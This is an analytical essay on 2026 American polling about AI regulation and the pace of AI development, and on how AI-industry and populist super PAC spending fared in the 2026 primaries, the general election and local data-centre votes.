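The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, which generally makes its results more reliable than those of polls whose participants sign up online.

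Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, including AP-NORC's.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
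| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep going, or speed up? | 77% stop or slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 59% too quickly |

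Quinnipiac and CBS asked questions with nearly the same four choices about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 percentage points. Quinnipiac's question gave safety as a reason to stop or slow down and implied that the delay would be temporary. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop and 14% wanted them to keep the current pace. CBS gave no reason, and found 12% for stopping and 37% for the current pace.

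Sampling error would explain a difference of only four or five points. Question wording probably accounts for most of the gap, though the pollsters' different interviewing methods may account for some of it. A campaigner for a pause can cite Quinnipiac's 77%, while an opponent can cite the 12% in the CBS poll who wanted to stop.

Support for AI rules in general is very high. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found lower support for government regulation, at nearly two-thirds of voters, perhaps because "independent safety standards" sounds more appealing than "government regulation". Neither question covered thresholds, audits or fines,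 the details that legislators fought over in California and New York.

The public has little confidence in either the politicians who would regulate AI or the companies they would regulate. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This puts candidates at a disadvantage if opponents can link them to AI money, whether from Greg Brockman or from Anthropic's staff. Rasmussen found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI, but in the AP-NORC poll 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

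### Danger to humanity

Polls on whether AI could destroy humanity vary even more. Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A *Politico* poll the same month found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Forlini. In a poll by *The Argument*, only 27% thought extinction because of AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so events may explain some of the difference. The questions' wording may also explain some of it, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely.

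Open Philanthropy had invested in *The Argument*, but the magazine's figure is the least alarming of the three, so there is no sign that the investment led it to exaggerate public fear.

Forlini cited the *Politico* figure as a sign that hostility to AI had grown since the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism. A single poll cannot show growth, and *Politico* published this one only two days after Trump's first posts on the subject.

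*Politico* also asked more than 2,000 adults to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. 62% said they would stop and hope other laboratories did the same, including 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans. Wilkins (2026) concluded in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* that an anti-AI presidential candidate would easily beat a pro-AI one. The poll can't support that, because respondents had to assume they had already seen signs of catastrophe, and even then 38% would have carried on.

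Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. AI safety groups work on both dangers, but much of their publicity in 2026 was about autonomous agents.

### Data centres

Opposition to local data centres is one of the clearest results in AI polling. Gallup found that 71% opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026). An earlier poll, from September 2025 and cited by Fortune (2025), found that 44% would welcome one nearby. The two questions differ, so the figures do not measure the change precisely, but Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) also reported rising opposition in July.

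Electricity is a large part of the reason for this opposition. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their main concern about AI, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. AI safety groups have mostly campaigned about other dangers, so their donors are an unlikely source of the opposition. The opposition is a more direct problem for the abundance movement, because many of its groups want data centres and their power supply built faster. People can support building in general and still oppose a project near their home, as happens with housing.

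### Concern before and after the campaigns

Surveys that ask the same question over time provide a rough test of David Sacks's claim that effective altruist donors created public distrust of AI. If he were right, concern should have risen as the donors spent more.

The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By 2025, 50% were more concerned, up 13 points from 2021, according to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future* (2025). The share who were more excited fell from 18% to 10%. Nearly all the growth in concern came between December 2022, when Pew's figure was 38%, and August 2023, when it was 52%. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the open letter asking for a pause followed in March 2023. The letter may have contributed, but millions of people were also trying the technology for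 the first time.

The donors spent far more after that, and the AI super PACs and influencer campaigns came even later. Yet in August 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, much as in 2023. Concern did rise among young adults, who were worried about jobs.

Other poll series also show that concern about AI predates the campaigns. Research!America (2026), which campaigns for medical research, has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about risks such as job loss, lost privacy and misuse of data. About 33% chose the risks in 2020 and 49% in 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025, but the figure had been 75% before that.

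These trends count against Sacks's claim that the donors created public distrust. They don't rule out a smaller effect, such as persuading people already uneasy about AI to support government action, because none of the surveys compares people who saw the groups' messages with people who did not.

The September 2026 dispute over Dario Amodei's essay seems to have changed who was worried about AI more than how many people were. YouGov (2026) found in both May and October that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. Excluding the 7% who answered "don't know" in October would raise that month's figure to 76%, so there may have been a modest rise. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had barely changed since March.

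The gap between the parties widened, however. Democrats were 10 points more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI in the January Fox poll and 9 points more in YouGov's May poll. The gap was 22 to 27 points in the CBS, AP-NORC and YouGov polls taken after Trump called fears of AI a hoax on 14 September. In YouGov's polls, worry rose from 77% to 82% among Democrats and fell from 68% to 59% among Republicans.

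This is consistent with voters taking cues from their party's leaders. Democratic candidates were also using the issue against Trump by then, so both parties may have contributed. But 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll and 59% in YouGov's October poll still thought AI was moving too fast.

### How much AI matters to voters

After the election, each side could cite a poll that supported its view of how much AI had mattered to voters. Gage reported that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported that AI came last in a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote.

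| Poll | Who answered | What they had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Voters, November | Rate how much AI and data centres affected their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| *The Argument* | Registered voters, May–June | Choose their top two issues | 6% |
| Cygnal | Voters, November | Identify what drove their vote | 1% |
| *New York Times*/Siena | Voters, October | Name the most important issue in their own words | Under 0.5% for AI or data centres |

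These results are compatible because a voter can call five issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that even more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than cited AI. They wrote for the Center for AI Safety, which sponsored SB 1047 and would benefit if politicians thought AI decided elections, so this caveat is somewhat more credible.

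Industry-backed groups argued before the election that AI would not change many votes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who reported the *Times*/Siena result in *Was this the AI election?*, agreed that AI was not a top issue by itself but thought the truth lay somewhere between the two sides' accounts. Voters can still care about an issue that is not their first priority, and when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

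Blue Rose Research, David Shor's Democratic polling firm, ranks issues using MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most important issue from short lists. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. The firm's March report for a climate coalition, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), ranked AI 30th of 40 and found that it was still rising fastest. AI was therefore gaining attention at least six months before the events of September.

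Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported from Blue Rose's data that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. AI could outrank those issues and still rank low overall. If it was 29th or 30th, they must have ranked even lower.

### Polls by groups with a stake in the answer

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. When people had to choose between policies, mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. The institute has an interest in this result because it wants stronger regulation, but Quinnipiac, which does not campaign on AI, also found 86% in favour of independent standards.

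Forced choices can exaggerate a conflict, though. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results that names no sponsor, reports a September poll that asked 1,007 likely voters whether they prioritised safety or innovation. 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation. Respondents who wanted both had to pick one or say they weren't sure, so the share who value innovation may be higher than 12%.

Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, polled 2,257 likely voters on federal preemption. It described a bill in Congress that "would prevent states from passing their own laws" on AI, and 52% sided against the bill and 35% with it. Republicans were almost evenly divided, 47% to 41%. Demand Progress had already asked respondents whether the government would regulate business too much or not enough, which may have made them think about weak regulation. Its description of the bill also left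 out any federal rules that might replace the state ones.

Leading the Future presents the same policy as one national law instead of many conflicting ones. A poll using that description would probably find more support, but it would be just as incomplete unless respondents were told that stricter state laws would disappear. A fair question would state both effects and how strict the federal law would be. Legislators should apply the same check to any preemption poll from the super PACs.

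Demand Progress had also tested the abundance movement's appeal in May 2025, in a poll of 1,200 registered voters. The abundance argument was that the problem is "bottlenecks" in building homes, energy and infrastructure, and that interest groups and community groups exploit well-meant regulations. The populist argument was that the problem is the power of big corporations. About 56% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who made the populist argument, and about 44% said the same of the abundance argument.

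The wording favours the populist message. "Bottlenecks" is abstract, and agreeing with the abundance message meant siding against community groups. Few candidates would ask voters to do that in a campaign speech, and they would be more likely to promise cheaper homes. Voters can also agree with both messages, since a city may have restrictive zoning and powerful landlords. The result is fair evidence that one version of the abundance argument was less popular, but only weak evidence about the movement's policies.

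Populist views were also popular in a Blue Rose survey of 6,265 people in December 2025, in which 56% thought that corporations were raising prices unfairly and wanted stronger price controls, while 22% preferred to leave prices to the market. The survey did not test an abundance message against the populist one.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a technology think tank that generally favours light regulation, accused Blue Rose of giving most prominence to its most alarming figure. Blue Rose had found that 69% expected superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful, but also that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic. ITIF was right that readers needed both results. It also dismissed the 69% figure as an answer about science fiction, but that objection became harder to defend after the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed Amodei's warning in September.

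### Experiments on arguments and sponsors

An ordinary poll measures opinion at one moment. Researchers test whether a message changes opinion by randomly assigning some people to see it and comparing their answers with those of people who did not. Much less of the public evidence about AI policy comes from these experiments than from polls, and campaigns have little reason to publish results that would help their opponents.

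Blue Rose tested how much an advertisement about AI moved voters towards Democratic candidates. According to ITIF, the script claimed that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure with no credible basis. Even a large effect would show only that a frightening false claim can win votes. A useful comparison would have included an advertisement with a defensible estimate and another with the best argument against regulation.

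CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a larger survey, conducted with Blue Rose, that showed people arguments for and against 79 policies for AI's economic effects, from special taxes on AI to wage insurance. Including both sides makes the results a better guide to how support for a proposal might hold up in a campaign, but if every respondent saw both arguments, the survey can't measure how much either one changed people's minds. CSAIP, which also helps to develop such policies, acknowledged that it will be hard to win public support for some of the most ambitious ones.

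*Partisan Ties Shape How Voters View Campaign AI* (University at Albany, 2026) describes research by Seulki Lee-Geiller on campaigns that use AI to communicate with voters. People's views of fairness and trust depended on which party they believed was using the AI. The study does not measure what happens when a party leader endorses or attacks an AI law, but it makes the widening gap between the parties after Trump's posts easier to understand.

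The closest evidence on the effect of revealing a message's funder comes from election advertising, not AI. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler randomly varied what they told people about who was behind an attack advertisement. Advertisements from unknown groups were more effective than the same attacks from a candidate. Telling people about the group's donors made the two about equally effective.

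If the result carries over, Think Big and Jobs and Democracy both benefit from names that do not mention AI. Disclosure would probably weaken both networks' advertisements, perhaps by more than in the original experiment, because few people trust AI executives. Voters may react differently to an investor who opposes regulation than to an AI company that supports it, or they may distrust both as AI money, as the populist groups hope.

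Researchers could test this by showing voters the same advertisement with either the committee's name alone or its name and largest donors. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in support. That sample would be larger than those in most of the polls above, but either network could easily afford it.

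## What the 2026 election results show about the money

The 2026 elections were a limited test of the effect of AI groups' campaign money, though a more direct one than polls. AI super PACs spent more than a third of their money on one New York primary. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Democrats then won most of the close races in a wave election, regardless of which side the AI groups had backed.

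### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent money to defeat him and Public First to elect him, for a combined $21.3 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, also counted the smaller super PACs that favour regulation and put the totals at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, well ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy.

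Leading the Future ran advertisements telling voters that they couldn't trust Bores. It pointed out that Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 to support him in 2022, according to a newspaper report reposted by News Times (2026). One advertisement included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Public First ran advertisements presenting his AI law as the reason to elect him. Both sides therefore treated AI safety as something voters wanted. In the advertisements described, Leading the Future attacked Bores's supporters and did not argue against his law.

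Bores lost even though Leading the Future, which opposed him, spent less than half as much as the other side, but its spending may not explain his loss. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher. Together with the $8 million spent against Bores, that comes to $18 million, almost as much as the $19 million spent for Bores. Rogelberg also reported that Lasher was the favourite.

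Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate. When Axios asked about the result, the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

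Calvin's account fits the timing, but along with sympathy, the attacks brought Bores national news coverage and millions of dollars in supporting advertisements. We can't tell from a single race which of these raised his vote. Bores claimed a more modest benefit. According to Bot Mutiny, he told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress thought both networks had fallen short. Public First had wanted to say it elected a champion of AI regulation. Leading the Future had removed one champion and got another, because Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not be "taking my cues" from either company. Kovacevich represents technology firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, so he had no obvious reason to play down a success for Leading the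 Future. His reading is the most convincing of the three, because the seat went to someone with much the same position on AI.

### The general election

Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats in November, including those in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). They also took more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

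In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, put it at almost $4.1 million, including spending on her primary runoff. The network's Republican committee spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district, who also lost.

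Gage counts Laurie Buckhout's defeat in North Carolina's 1st district as the network's third loss in a competitive general election. But White found that Leading the Future spent its $509,000 on Buckhout in the Republican primary, which she won. The only AI group White lists in the general election is Guardrails Alliance, which spent $612,000 against her.

Public First's Democratic candidates did better than its Republican ones. The four Democrats whom Gage names all won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Of the five named Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, and his main opponent was an independent. As with Buckhout, some of Public First's money went to primaries. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican nomination in Alabama's 2nd district, but he then lost to the Democratic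 incumbent even though the district had been redrawn to favour Republicans.

Florida's 25th district offers an unusual comparison because Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, which fits a Democratic wave better than a revolt against AI-industry money, although he may have won for local reasons.

Every candidate the populist groups targeted lost. Guardrails Alliance targeted five and Tomorrow Together targeted six. Both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten candidates in total, nine of them Republicans.

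### How safe seats raise a win rate

Super PACs often publish the share of their candidates who won. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided nearly the same races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

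| Fairshake's races | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake could have lost every competitive race and still advertised a win rate of 80% (74 out of 92). But about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates. It won one out of four competitive general elections and lost the most expensive, in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $64 million to help Husted against the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

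The Ohio race also distorts the combined figures for crypto and AI. White's early count found that the two industries' super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto's spending in Ohio made up about 86% of the money on the losing side, so the total is weak evidence about AI groups, which spent far less.

Claims about the AI networks need similar care. Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* reported that industry groups had won nearly all their races so far. Yet after the Illinois primaries in March, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries had "spent big and lost often". These reports can both be accurate if a network backs many favourites and loses the few close races. Leading the Future had joined nearly 30 races by June. If it had backed 25 certain winners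 and lost three close races, it could have claimed a win rate of 89%.

The next table leaves out safe seats as far as possible. It covers the general-election races that Gage and White single out, and counts a race as a success if the group got the result it wanted. It also includes Alliance for a Better Future, Leading the Future's conservative ally, which backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas.

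| Group | Races | Successes | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 4 | 1 | Supported three Republicans and one Democrat |
| Alliance for a Better Future | 4 | 0 | Supported four Republicans |
| Public First, Democrats | 4 | 4 | Supported four Democrats |
| Public First, Republicans | 5 | 1 | Supported five Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance | 5 | 5 | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat |
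| Tomorrow Together | 6 | 6 | Opposed six Republicans |

Leading the Future's record depends on which races count. Gage writes that it lost every competitive race it entered, which gives zero wins in three races, but also lists Moskowitz as a win outside its safe seats. Counting him makes the record one win in four. If Buckhout is then left out, because the network helped her only in the primary, the record is one in three. These are too few races to support a firm claim that the network's help is useless or that it hurts candidates.

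Public First won five of its nine races, or 56%. At most 43% of the first $23.3 million it spent went to supporting winners, because $13.2 million of it was spent on Bores, who lost. By the same measure, the $8.2 million Leading the Future spent against Bores counts as a success, even though Lasher, who beat him, supports the same law.

### Separating the money from the wave

The table includes 24 different candidates. Five of the six Democrats won and 17 of the 18 Republicans lost, so a candidate's party predicted the result in 22 cases. The exceptions were Ricketts and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. Knowing which AI group helped a candidate would barely improve that prediction.

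The populists' perfect record is less impressive when compared with the results for the other Republicans in the table. All nine Republicans whom Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together opposed lost, but so did eight of the nine whom neither group opposed. If each target had the same eight-in-nine chance of losing without any attack, all nine would lose about 35% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a national swing affects many races at once.

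This comparison is rough because it covers only candidates whom commentators picked out, some ran for the Senate and others for the House, and the nine that the populists left alone had help from one AI network or another. A better study would compare vote margins in similar districts with and without AI money. Allies of Turning Point USA, a conservative group that also did poorly in the election, defended it with this kind of comparison, saying that many Republicans without its backing had lost by similar margins, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed by Political Wire's *Turning Point USA Bet On the Midterms and Lost* (2026).

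The wave was likely to help or hurt each network depending on which candidates it had chosen to support or attack. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that by the end of October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Industry groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. If Republicans had won the same close races, the industry groups would have looked powerful and the populists foolish, even if every advertisement had affected voters in the same way.

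Gomez's defeat is the best evidence for the populists' strategy, since a swing against Republicans cannot explain it. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group had set out to oppose such candidates in both parties. But incumbents lose for many reasons, and one race cannot show that his connection to AI money was decisive.

Like AI groups, the biggest Republican super PACs spent money on races they lost. The investor Rattner (2026) calculated that they spent $1.5 billion on those races. That is about 20 times what AI super PACs spent in the whole election cycle.

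Past research suggests that campaign spending has weak effects on votes. Donors prefer strong candidates, so a simple correlation between money and votes exaggerates the effect of spending. To avoid this problem, the economist Steven Levitt compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that each candidate's lasting strengths and weaknesses cancelled out. His 1994 study found that spending had a very small effect. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as door-to-door canvassing and mail. Their best estimate of its effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

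Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns have more room to persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party labels, so the networks' focus on primaries makes sense. The networks may also have more influence than their November losses suggest, because the primary in a safe district effectively decides who goes to Congress. In Illinois's 8th district, for example, Leading the Future spent more than $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won the Democratic nomination for an open seat. Common Dreams credits crypto and pro-Israel groups with helping her too.

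White's *Election results*, an election-night count that combines crypto and AI money, found that the groups had met their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. Only 72% of the money went to the winning side, which suggests that the groups spent more heavily on the races they lost. Many of the 88 seats were also safe for an incumbent, and those primaries are a weaker guide to the networks' influence than Bean's race.

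### Votes on data centres

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Almost 20 were in Ohio, and the one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Semafor's report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter and that Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating limits on developers seeking tax breaks.

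These results are better evidence of public opinion than the congressional races, because a ballot measure has no party label. The wave may still have helped by bringing more Democrats to the polls, but it can hardly explain 40 wins out of 41. More seriously, such measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the 41 votes don't show that 98% of American towns would reject a data centre. The results are still consistent with national polls in which large majorities oppose one nearby.

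Local votes on data centres also concern a different question from the campaign for AI safety laws. A resident may vote against a data centre because of noise, water or electricity bills and have no opinion on safety plans for advanced models. The votes do not measure the power of super PAC money either, because the networks' federal totals do not cover local measures.

Commentators disagreed about whether the congressional results also reflected voters' views on AI. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped shape important races. In *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, Landymore (2026) mocked technology insiders who thought otherwise. South Carolina best supports Chow's view, because Andrews made data centres part of her attack on Graham. But Democrats won Senate seats in other Republican states that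 night, so Andrews might have won without the issue. Hiscott and Hendrycks thought AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear.

Many of the networks' advertisements were not about AI. Fortune reported that their advertisements in the Illinois primaries mentioned AI only occasionally. A voter who rejected a candidate after seeing such an advertisement was therefore not necessarily rejecting the AI industry.

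### Influence without winning

A super PAC can affect lawmakers even if it rarely changes an election. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that these groups spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First signaled that it would support them. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told the Texas Tribune that AI money "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote".

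The choice of target in Manhattan fits this explanation. Leading the Future spent against Bores, who had led the effort on the RAISE Act, even though Lasher had co-sponsored it. The group had little reason to prefer Lasher if it cared only about the seat's next vote on AI. Bores was the obvious target if it wanted to discourage other legislators from writing such bills.

Successful deterrence is hard to observe. A legislator who drops a bill out of fear never becomes a target, so no spending appears in the filings. Public accounts are likely to come from legislators who defied the industry, since those who gave in have good reason to keep quiet. Campaign Legal Center argues that the mere presence or absence of super PAC money can decide who is able to run a serious campaign. A list of winners and losers would not show that effect either.

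The threat also weakens as more politicians ignore it. Leading the Future ended the cycle with a little over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. A member of Congress who sponsored a strict AI bill alone could expect to be attacked, but if 20 members sponsored it together, each would face about a 10% chance. The threat should therefore work best against a lone sponsor early in a debate and worst against a popular bill with many supporters.

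The public record from 2026 shows few signs that politicians feared the AI industry's money. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won his race for the state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He made AI super PAC money an issue in his campaign and promised to continue his work on AI. Illinois enacted its AI safety law almost unanimously in July, a month after Bores lost. Axios concluded from the June primaries that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". These examples rule out a general retreat from AI regulation, but some members of Congress may have quietly become more cautious.

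In 2024, Brian Armstrong of the crypto company Coinbase boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", and Fairshake took credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat. Brown's return to the Senate in 2026 made that threat much weaker, and White thinks lawmakers now have less reason to fear the crypto network. Leading the Future has even less evidence of its power, since its most prominent success put a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act on course for Congress.

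The populist groups are trying to make candidates afraid that they will lose if they take the industry's money. This can work if other candidates believe that Guardrails Alliance caused its five targets' defeats, whether or not it did. Fairshake benefited in the same way after 2024 from the belief that it had ended Brown's career. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

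Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles and has pointed to 2028. Before then, the new Congress will provide a better test of whether the group deters legislators. If the threat works, members who face difficult primaries should become less willing to sponsor AI bills than they were before the attack on Bores, while members in secure seats should change less. A drop in both groups would suggest another cause, such as a change in party strategy.
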